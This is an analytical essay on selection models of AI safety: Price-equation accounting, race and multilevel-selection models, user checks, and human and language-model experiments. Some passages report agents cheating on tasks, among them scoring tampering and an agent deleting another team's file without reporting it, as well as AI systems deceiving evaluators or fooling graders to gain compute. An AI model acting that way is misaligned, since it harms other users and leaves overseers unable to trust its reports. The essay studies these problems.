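Michael Harré's *From Firms to Computation* adapts the equation to companies in which people and AI agents work together. The trait is performance, such as an agent's accuracy. Fitness is influence or growth, which for an AI system includes how often people use it and how much computing power it receives. Harré rightly stresses that performance and fitness can diverge. A company may limit the use of its most capable system for safety reasons, and a mediocre department may grow because it is good at winning budgets.

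Harré's basic equation has a covariance between groups and an average covariance within groups, but no transmission term. The accompanying text describes the second term as the transmission of changes within groups, weighted by group fitness. That description would fit the standard equation before its last expansion, where one term covers all the change within a group. Harré's formula keeps only the part due to selection, so it is correct only if no person learns and no AI system gets an update. According to the paper's appendix, developers can update AI systems far faster than people's abilities change, so the missing term is likely to be large. Harré also lists the frequency of updates as a measure of an AI system's fitness, which mixes growth with transmission.

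Harré also gives every group the same weight regardless of size, which makes sense for a question about the average company but not about the average conversation. Equal weights make no difference for A and B in the first period, when they are the same size. In the second period, when A has 72 units and B has 48, equal weights would put the rise in the industry's safe share at 0.037 instead of the correct 0.032. The error could be much larger in an industry where one developer gets a hundred times as much use as another.

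A second equation, for mixed groups, divides selection within groups into one covariance for people and another for AI agents. It then adds two cross terms, one pairing people's fitness with AI performance and one pairing AI fitness with people's performance. This does not match the standard form either. Suppose a single firm has ten people, each with performance 1 and fitness 1, and ten AI agents, each with performance 2 and fitness 3. After one period the ten people are still there and the AI agents count for thirty, so average performance rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Harré's equation gives no change, because all the people are alike and all the AI agents are alike, which makes all its covariances zero.

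The decomposition is missing a term for selection between people and AI agents. The standard form weights the covariance within each kind of worker by that kind's share of all workers, then adds a term that multiplies the difference in average fitness between the two kinds by their difference in average performance. The cross terms, which pair one kind's fitness with the other's performance, don't belong in the identity because the change in the average depends on how each worker's fitness covaries with its own performance. They might still be useful in a regression. If people who work with better AI tools win more promotions, contextual analysis could measure that as an effect of the tools they work with.

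Harré chose the Price equation partly because it requires no assumptions about causes, but then interprets a positive covariance between groups, in the appendix, as a pressure in favor of coordination and good management. This repeats the by-product mistake, since the firm with the better employees may be growing because of those employees, regardless of its management. The paper also treats Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources as rules that alter these covariances, which would need a form of the equation whose terms add up to the total change.

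### Trying the equation on cheating rates

A real partition needs a trait that differs between models of the same developer and a record of how much people used each model at two dates. One test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on December 1, 2026, measures such a trait, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The Price equation works as well with these rates as with zeros and ones.

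*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish a task in its definition of cheating. In one run, an agent freeing up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The test ran each variant of a scenario five times, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 percent, for example, has an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

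OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) is probably the best public source on how much each model is used. Software developers use OpenRouter to access many companies' models, and it ranks those models by the number of tokens (fragments of text) they process. The table lists some of Gray Swan's rates alongside OpenRouter's weekly rankings for late October and early November.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Weekly tokens, late October | Weekly tokens, early November |
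|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 8.23 trillion | 6.75 trillion |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | not in top ten | not in top ten |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | not in top ten | not in top ten |
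| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | not in top ten | not in top ten |

Cheating rates differ enough between models from the same company to make this split worthwhile. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, far more than the margins of error could explain. If ten percent of Google's use moved from the first model to the second, Google's average cheating rate would fall by about 5.5 percentage points without any change to either model.

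The rates also suggest that transmission can have a large effect. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. For customers whom Anthropic moved from one to the other, the cheating rate fell by ten percentage points in one step. Selection would have needed a large shift in market share to reduce cheating as much. Two models are weak evidence, however, and a successor can also be worse.

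We can't calculate the partition because the usage lists cover only the top ten models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tenth in mid-September with 2.43 trillion tokens a week. It isn't in either of the later lists, where the tenth model had 5.19 trillion and then 4.39 trillion, so its usage may have collapsed or grown by more than half. Also, the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models in the table have Gray Swan reports dated mid-November, and some of them may not have been on sale when OpenRouter counted usage.

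Claude Opus 5.5 has a figure at both dates, and a growth factor of 0.82, but a covariance can't be calculated from one model. Even the direction of that change is doubtful, because Anthropic's share of all requests on OpenRouter rose from 5.5 to 5.8 percent over roughly the same fortnight. The two results are hard to compare, though, because tokens and requests are different measures of use, models vary in how many tokens they use on a task, and Anthropic sells other models too.

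A partition between developers alone also needs figures for individual models, because a developer's average cheating rate depends on which models its customers use. Google's share of requests, for example, apparently fell from 20.1 to 13.6 percent between the weeks beginning October 19 and November 2. If all of Google's requests had gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, this loss would have lowered the industry's average cheating rate by 4.1 percentage points, before counting what the developers who gained share added to it. If they had all gone to a model that cheats as rarely as Gemini 4 Neon, the reduction would have been only half a point.

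The most important missing data are the weekly use of every model Gray Swan tested, at two dates when all the models being compared were available. Cheating rates for the models that handle most of the traffic are the next most important. Seven of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in early November came from Chinese developers, while Faisal counts only four models with openly downloadable weights among the 20 in the test, so much of that traffic probably went to models with no measured cheating rate. Measuring transmission would require repeating the test, since a developer can change a model without changing its name.

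Even with all of this, the result would describe only OpenRouter, not the whole industry. OpenRouter's data exclude conversations in ChatGPT's and Gemini's own apps, and its customers are mostly programmers, who may care more than other people about an agent that deletes files. Each developer could already calculate the within-developer term for its own products, since it knows how much use each model gets. Calculating the between-developer term would require rivals to pool their figures or give them to a third party.

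## Models of when costly safety spreads among developers

The Price equation takes growth rates as given. A formal model derives them from assumptions about what developers, users and AI systems gain from each choice, so it can predict whether safety will spread if those assumptions hold.

### Races to be first

The best-known early model treats AI development as a race that one team wins outright. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives each of n teams a random skill level between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works instead of causing a disaster.

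A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when

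*safety = µ ÷ (e × n)*

(Teams choose full safety if the formula gives 1 or more.)

With µ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. Each team has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50 percent chance that its AI works, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, each would still have won half the time, and the expected payoff would have been 0.5. With five teams, the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent. When e is 0.5, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 percent.

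The race is more dangerous when the teams know their own skill, or everyone's. In the first example, this knowledge raises the risk to 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. When skills are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety the most.

In this model, each team calculates its best reply to the others, so no strategy spreads or dies out. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models the race as a selection process, in which teams copy others that earn more. Two teams at a time race through a series of rounds, earning some income in each, and the first to finish wins a prize. Unsafe teams work faster and avoid the cost of safety, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

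If the prize can be won soon and is far larger than the income along the way, only the prize matters. The table shows expected payoffs when unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 percent risk of a setback. The unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 0.5 | about 0 |
| Unsafe team | 0.6 | 0.3 |

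Two safe teams share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe team beats a safe one and earns 1.5 per round, but keeps it only 40 percent of the time, so it averages 0.6. Two unsafe teams share that 0.6 and get 0.3 each. A team therefore earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, even though both would earn more if both were safe.

At this speed, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones whenever the risk of a setback is above 0.33. But imitation favors unsafe development until the risk reaches 0.78. Between those values, selection among teams leaves them all worse off. With more teams this range widens, because it becomes more likely that an unsafe team wins.

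In the part of the range below a risk of about 0.67, a team gains by being unsafe even if it is certain that its rival is safe, so both teams would be tempted to break any agreement to be safe. Above 0.67, a team with a safe rival does better to stay safe too, but unsafe development still spreads because a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses everything. If teams could verify each other's safety, they would have no reason to cheat above 0.67, but below it they would also need penalties for cheating.

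Han and colleagues argue that safety rules would reduce welfare, which they define as the teams' average payoff, when the risk is below 0.33. In their model, a setback wipes out the unsafe team's own earnings, and in one variant it also hurts the other teams, but nobody outside the race loses anything. Their argument for leaving low-risk races alone therefore doesn't apply to an AI system that could harm the public.

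The result also depends on the prize being near and decisive. If the prize is far off, income from each round matters more, and safe teams usually take over unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of detection are low. Today's AI developers earn money from each model while hoping for a decisive lead, so neither case fully describes them.

### Groups that split and replace one another

These races have only one level of competition. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak added a second. Individuals in their model belong to groups, and cooperators pay a cost to give a larger benefit to another member of the same group. Those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. A group that reaches its maximum size occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then disappears to make room. If splits are rare and payoffs have only a slight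 effect on reproduction, selection favors cooperation when

*benefit ÷ cost > 1 + (group size ÷ number of groups)*

Because splits are rare, one type has usually taken over a group before the group divides. Almost all variation then lies between groups, which makes the rule b × F > c easiest to satisfy. However, a cooperator must first take over its own group, where it is at a disadvantage, and this is harder in a large group.

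With five developers in each of two countries, the formula gives 1 + 5/2, or 3.5. To spread, a safety practice that costs a developer $1 million would have to be worth more than $3.5 million to the other developers in its country.

Even this is too optimistic, because the formula is an approximation for large numbers of groups. The fuller condition divides group size by two less than the number of groups. For ten countries this makes little difference, raising the required ratio from 1.5 to about 1.6. With two countries the divisor is zero, and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. The advantage a cooperative group gets from splitting more often then only cancels out the help its cooperators gave to non-cooperators while taking over the group.

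The model fits countries badly in other ways too. A country does not split in two when it fills up with AI developers, and no other country disappears as a result. Staff and ideas cross borders, and Traulsen and Nowak found that migration raises the required ratio. The model assumes slight differences in growth, but those between AI companies are often large. It also assumes that the benefit stays inside the country, but much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people elsewhere. Labs whose staff leave to found new labs are a closer match, although an old lab doesn't close when a new one opens.

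Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process, but a reply, *Group selection and kin selection*, showed that kin selection theory gives all the same results.

Models with several levels are still rare. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that models of mixed human and AI societies typically treat artificial agents as independent, even though one company may own many of them. They suggest hierarchical models in which agents, groups and organizations interact.

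### Users who check

Developers can also profit from safety if customers reward it. In 2024, after ridicule in the media, Google corrected an AI search feature that had recommended putting glue on pizza. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models developers who sell either safe or unsafe products. Some users always buy, some never do, and others follow the advice of a media outlet. That outlet is either careless, with advice that is right half the time, or reliable, with advice that is right with probability q but costs something to follow.

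A developer earns the same from every sale but pays extra to make its product safe. The careless outlet recommends safe and unsafe products equally often, so only followers of the reliable outlet make a difference. From the payoffs, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when

*share of users who follow the reliable outlet × (2q − 1) × income per sale > cost of safety*

Suppose a sale brings in 4 and safety costs 1. If the outlet is right 90 percent of the time, 31 percent of users must follow it for safety to pay. If it is right 70 percent of the time, 63 percent must follow it. At 60 percent accuracy, safety would not pay even if everyone followed it.

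Simulations by Fonseca and colleagues produced high levels of safe development and adoption under some conditions, and none when reports were too inaccurate or when either reports or safety cost too much. The arrangement also has a built-in weakness, because once nearly all products are safe, a user does better to buy without paying for reports. Users who still pay for them protect everyone else at their own expense, so they too are tempted to stop.

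Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, find a similar weakness when users deal with the same developer repeatedly. They define trust as checking less often, because checks take time or money. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round of use, for up to ten rounds, and safety costs 1 per round. A safe developer averages 3 per round. An unsafe one averages 4 from a user who never checks, but only 0.4 over the ten rounds from one who checks and leaves after the first. Checks can therefore make safety the more profitable choice, even without regulation. But when every developer is safe, checking is a waste, and unsafe developers can earn more than safe ones from users who stop checking.

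A penalty larger than the cost of safety removes the incentive to skip safety, but only while developers have users. Without customers, a safe developer still pays for safety, while an unsafe one pays nothing. Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes: nobody uses AI and developers make it unsafe, everybody uses unsafe AI, or everybody uses safe AI. The last requires penalties above the cost of safety and checks easy enough that users make them at least occasionally. The model represents regulators only by the size of the penalty, so it leaves out a government's choice to keep penalties low to help its own industry.

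In both models, the person who chooses an unsafe product is the one it harms. If the product served its buyer well but harmed a stranger, a self-interested buyer would have no reason to avoid it, even with accurate reviews and easy checks.

### Selection among AI systems

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. That allocation determines a system's fitness. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier design.

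Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model, because a line of systems could keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

Suppose people try to reward usefulness, but a system can gain extra computing power by fooling them. A system with a usefulness of 8 that gains 2 through deception gets as much computing power as an honest system with a usefulness of 10. A system with a usefulness of 10 that also gains 2 through deception gets more than either. Harris shows that when deception adds to fitness in this way, selection favors usefulness and deception together. The result would change if evaluators caught most deception and punished it.

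Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgment. Systems would then have no human judge to manipulate, but they may attack the scoring instead. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. An objective task may also fail to measure traits that people want to protect, such as candour. Harris's model is simpler than reality because its systems do not communicate or adapt their designs to the behaviour of other systems or people.

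The model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) includes people whose numbers and responses also change. An AI system can spend part of its resources on a service to people or use them all to replicate. If the service makes people better able to support AI in general, rival systems benefit as much as the helpful ones, which therefore gain no advantage. Rival developers benefit in the same way when one developer delays a model.

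Helpfulness can spread if people reward the systems that provide it. Let c be what a system gives up by helping and B the reward, both as fractions of its normal output, and let r be how much more likely a helpful system is than a selfish one to receive the reward. If r × B is at least c, selection favors systems that always help. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with r measuring the accuracy of people's rewards instead of relatedness.

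Some helpfulness can survive without such rewards. Copies of a model share weights and data centers, so one failure can hit them all at once. If people restore helpful systems first, helping improves a lineage's chance of recovering. Suppose helping reduces output by 20 percent and such a failure occurs in 5 percent of the cycles of training and deployment. If people never restore a selfish system by mistake, selection favors a lineage that helps 25 percent of the time. If they restore helpful systems 90 percent of the time and selfish ones 10 percent, the favored rate of helping drops to 13 percent. If the systems can also restore themselves with a tenth of the capacity that people have, it drops to about 1 percent.

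Evaluators use their own resources to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, while everyone may share the benefit. Careful evaluation is therefore a public good too, and it can die out in the same way as the helpfulness it supports. Heavier penalties for selfish systems can't reliably replace it, because beyond a certain point a system gains more by appearing helpful or evading control than by changing its behaviour.

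### When competition serves users

Competition can also work in users' favor. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can do about as well with several biased AI providers as with one that fully shares her aims. One of its examples is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, their biases cancel out, so the average of their preferences equals the doctor's.

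Suppose the doctor's decisions are worse for patients than they could be. Since the doctor's preferences are the average of the companies' preferences, at least one company would also be better off if the doctor had the best possible advice. That company could gain by offering such advice and winning the doctor over. Bad advice therefore can't last once every company has made its best move.

The general condition is that some weighted sum of the providers' preferences, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's. Providers must also commit to how their models will converse, and they must reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing its model alone. Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

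- A user who talks to all the models and responds optimally does as well as with a perfectly aligned model, if such a model could lead her to her best decision.
- A user who simply reports her beliefs truthfully and usually, though not always, picks the better option does nearly as well. A perfectly aligned model must be able to teach her roughly how good each option is.
- A user who tries all the models and then sticks to the best one also does nearly as well, with no further assumption about what the models could teach her.

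They also tested whether the condition on preferences is realistic. They gave a language model 100 rewordings of one prompt and had each version judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted combination of the versions matched the original prompt's judgments much better than any single version did. The results from real opinion polls are more persuasive, because errors in rewordings of the same prompt could be expected to partly cancel out. In those polls, a combination of different language models matched people's answers more accurately than any individual model across a wide range of questions.

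The condition fails if all providers are biased in the same direction, because no weighted average of their preferences can remove a bias they all share. Each drug company wants doctors to prescribe its own drugs, but chatbot companies may all want their users to keep coming back. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about political slant or product placement, where providers' biases differ, than about sycophancy.

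*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users who want different things. Its main condition is that each provider's preferences split into a separate part for each user, and that for every user, some weighted sum of the providers' parts for her comes close to her own preferences. If providers can also tailor their models to individuals, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share.

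This guarantee no longer holds if everyone must get the same model. A provider might withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and there are equilibria in which the models reveal nothing useful to anyone. Under some further assumptions about the conversations, the guarantee can be restored by a stronger condition, which is that some providers' preferences are weighted sums of the users' preferences.

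Other assumptions about what providers want give less favorable results. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes platforms that choose from a fixed set of models and compete for market share. In one example, two platforms offer different models that suit different users, and average user welfare is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it and welfare falls to 0.84. The argument about the drug companies does not apply here because the platforms care about winning users, not about what users then decide.

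Even where the theorems apply, their guarantees cover only the user. In both papers by Collina and colleagues, a user's payoff depends on her own action and the state of the world. Harm to a stranger counts only if the user cares about it. The payoffs also omit harm that users do to one another. Two rival sellers might each get the best possible help with misleading advertisements, and both would count as well served even if the advertisements damaged both businesses.

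Under the theorems' conditions, a user can get help that harms other people. Suppose she wants software that collects other people's private data. Nine providers would rather she didn't have it, and a tenth cares only about giving her what she wants. The condition on preferences holds because the tenth provider's preferences match hers exactly and the other nine can have a weight of zero. If the remaining conditions also hold, she gets nearly the best help available, and the other nine providers' restraint doesn't protect the people whose data she collects.

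## Experiments on groups: hens, microbes, workers and players in a simulated AI race

Biologists have tested whether selection works as these models assume by controlling which hens or bacteria live together and which groups reproduce. Researchers cannot do this with companies, so they have instead measured how people behave when their groups compete or when they race each other.

### Hens selected by the cage

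Hens that share a cage may peck each other to death, so egg producers want hens that lay well in groups. According to an account on davidsloanwilson.world, breeders tested each hen in her own cage because they could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, but they made little progress. A hen alone has no other hens to peck, so breeders could not identify the aggressive ones this way.

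The geneticist William Muir selected whole cages of hens instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reported on a breeding program that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. The daughters of one cockerel shared a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a unit.

| | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
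| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per day from each living hen | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Hens survived about twice as many days and laid about 30 percent more often while alive, so most of the extra eggs came from fewer deaths. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the selected hens died at about the same rate in shared cages as unselected hens did in single-hen cages (9.1 percent).

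Selection between groups can therefore work quickly, but Muir's design favored it. He never picked one sister over another, so a hen could not get ahead by outdoing her cage-mates. Each cage also held a family, so hens were likely to live with others that had a similar tendency to peck. Kin selection explains the result equally well. The experiment doesn't show whether selection between cages or within them would have had the stronger effect if both had been operating.

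A more dramatic version of the story has circulated among managers since a 2015 TED talk by Margaret Heffernan. According to *Down with the Pecking Order* in Purdue Alumnus, Muir filled one cage with nine average hens and another with the nine best layers, and within a few generations six of the nine best layers were dead. The 1996 results come from a different comparison, with an unselected line housed one to a cage, so they can't show what breeding from the best individuals would have done. Muir told the magazine that he was happy to discuss animal breeding but wary of going further, because human culture evolves by learning.

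Customers mostly judge an AI developer by its own product, much as the earlier breeders judged a hen by her own eggs. Nobody selects developers by the welfare of the whole industry, the way Muir selected hens by how their whole cage did.

### Bacteria that share a signal

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009), Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler let both levels of selection act at once. They engineered two strains of *E. coli* that could resist an antibiotic only when a signal molecule was present. One strain, the producers, made the molecule. It passed freely between cells, so the other strain got the same protection without using resources to make it.

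In each of 21 trials, Chuang and colleagues mixed the strains in varying proportions and grew the mixtures in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers outgrew producers in every mixture, but mixtures that started with more producers grew larger (correlation 0.988). When the researchers pooled equal volumes of ten mixtures, they found that the producers' share of the total had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same as for developers A and B, where the share of safe use fell at each company but rose across the industry.

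The effect depended on timing. If the cultures had grown until they ran out of room, one that began with 20 percent producers would have ended up about as large as one that began with 80 percent, and the producers would have lost their only advantage. This would have been soft selection, as in the chip shortage example, where neither AI developer could outgrow the other.

It also depended on how much the groups differed. To make them differ by chance, Chuang and colleagues diluted a mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells. Some wells got mostly producers and others mostly non-producers. If each group starts from n randomly chosen cells, on average 1/n of all variation lies between groups, so F is 0.5 with two starting cells and 0.05 with twenty.

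The researchers then repeated the cycle, starting from a mixture with 10 percent producers. In each round they put an average of two or three cells in each well, let them grow, pooled all the wells and diluted the pool again. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95 percent of the population. Every dilution created new differences between wells, unlike in the example of A and B, where the rise in safety ended because A outgrew B and nothing created new differences between developers.

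This is the clearest demonstration of the mechanism, because the researchers measured the loss within groups and the gain overall in the same populations. The design also indicates that for costly safety measures to spread the same way in the AI industry, developers would have to differ from one another, regularly dissolve and remix their staff, and keep the benefits of the safety they paid for, as the signal stayed within each well. New labs founded by a few like-minded people might supply the differences, but existing companies don't dissolve and remix their staff at regular intervals.

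### Workers in competing firms

Firms could undergo a cultural version of this process. If competition drives out companies whose staff don't cooperate, habits of cooperation should become more common where competition is stronger. *The Origins of Human Prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) tested this idea with surveys and a laboratory experiment. Trust was higher among people who worked in firms facing more competition. It also rose among people in states where competition increased and among people who moved to more competitive industries. In the laboratory, participants whose groups faced stronger competition also became more trusting.

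Trusting people might prefer to work in competitive firms, which would explain the first result but not the laboratory one, because the experimenters decided how much competition each group faced. But no firm failed in the laboratory, and a person who becomes more trusting after changing jobs has changed as an individual. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. The results fit the idea that people pick up cooperative habits under competition, but they don't show that uncooperative firms died out.

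Trust is also an expectation about how other people will behave, which is different from a willingness to make sacrifices for them. Colleagues who trust one another don't necessarily trust a rival firm or treat the public more carefully.

### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a theoretical race like those Han had modelled earlier into a game for paid volunteers. Two participants, each playing a company, chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move advanced the company one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

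In each round, two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the fraction of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

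The table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same move throughout a race of average length (nine rounds).

| | Against a Safe rival | Against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival, and two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones. But a player whose rival always plays Safe can earn even more by being slightly less careful. One Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize with a setback risk of 7 or 10 percent, for expected earnings of about 103 or 99 points.

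Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected more Safe play when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but Unsafe moves made up 56 percent of choices in both versions. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

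The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after players' behaviour had departed from their original model. Unsafe play was more common in this version, at 64 percent, but the comparison is weak because the mix of participants differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. In regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and risk preference, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

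The findings about rivals are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just moved Unsafe. But in a regression they had planned, which allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were Unsafe throughout rather than replies to the last move.

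The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players moved Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an Unsafe move, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out a player's first move. For a player who had just moved Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by moving Unsafe.

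Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. The four strategies are always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after opening Safe and the other after opening Unsafe. When earnings strongly affect imitation, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent maximum risk and almost none at 90 percent. At 90 percent, the copying strategy that opens Safe does best. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, it stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, so it loses the prize but avoids any setback.

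People showed no such switch. Fernández Domingos and Han could approximate the participants' choices only by making imitation in the model 200 times less sensitive to earnings and allowing more random changes of strategy. The fit is therefore only modest evidence that selection explains what people did. Each participant ran a single race and had no chance to imitate a more successful player, so selection occurred only in the model. Pairs also did not compete with other pairs, so nothing in the experiment offset a Safe player's disadvantage against an Unsafe rival.

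### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, put language models into the same game. Each race was between copies of one model. The table compares the percentage of Unsafe moves with the evolutionary prediction under strong selection.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
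| Evolutionary prediction | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

(Each figure for a language model comes from 20 players in ten races. The figures for people leave out the first round.)

None of these models came close to the predicted collapse in Unsafe play as the risk rose from 60 to 90 percent. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe play fell by 18 points over that range instead of the predicted 96. OpenAI's two small models barely responded to the risk, and one of them was cautious even when caution cost it money.

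Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply from Unsafe to Safe, but at a lower risk than predicted. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it almost never played Unsafe at 60 percent either. At each level, it nearly always made the choice that earns the pair more when both players make it. Two Unsafe players earn 61.2 points each at 10 percent, against 59 for two Safe players, but only 27.2 each at 60 percent.

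In the evolutionary model, different strategies meet at random. When copies of one AI model play each other, a cautious player usually meets another cautious player, which is an extreme form of assortment. Claude Opus 5's restraint at 60 percent is therefore weak evidence of what it would do against a less careful model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its moves also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. With one story it never chose Unsafe at any risk level, while with others it chose Unsafe in up to a third of its moves.

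Instructions had a much larger effect than incentives. Describing the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This partly supports the domestication argument, since whoever writes a model's instructions can largely determine how it plays. But a competitive developer could use the same control to make its agents take more risks.

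Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano moved Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was alone in last place. With a risk-seeking executive, the rates were 63 percent in the lead and 50 percent in last place. This reversal could arise simply because frequent Unsafe moves carry a player into the lead. Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano moved Unsafe. All of these comparisons are exploratory and give at most weak support to the idea that falling behind causes risk-taking.

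### When outsiders bear the risk

Relative position matters in the simulated race because the rules give the whole prize to the leader, however small the lead. But commercial AI developers can earn money in second place, and they face many rivals, public scrutiny and the law. The prize was also only £2, so the experiment can't show how much safety a company would give up to gain a billion customers.

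In the race, the winner also bears the entire setback. If outsiders bore it instead, a player who always chose Unsafe would expect to keep 121.6 points against a Safe rival, compared with 59 for playing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, the figures would be 68 and 5.4. A player who cared only about points would then choose Unsafe over Safe at every level of risk. Real participants might show more restraint when strangers could be hurt, or less because their own earnings were secure.

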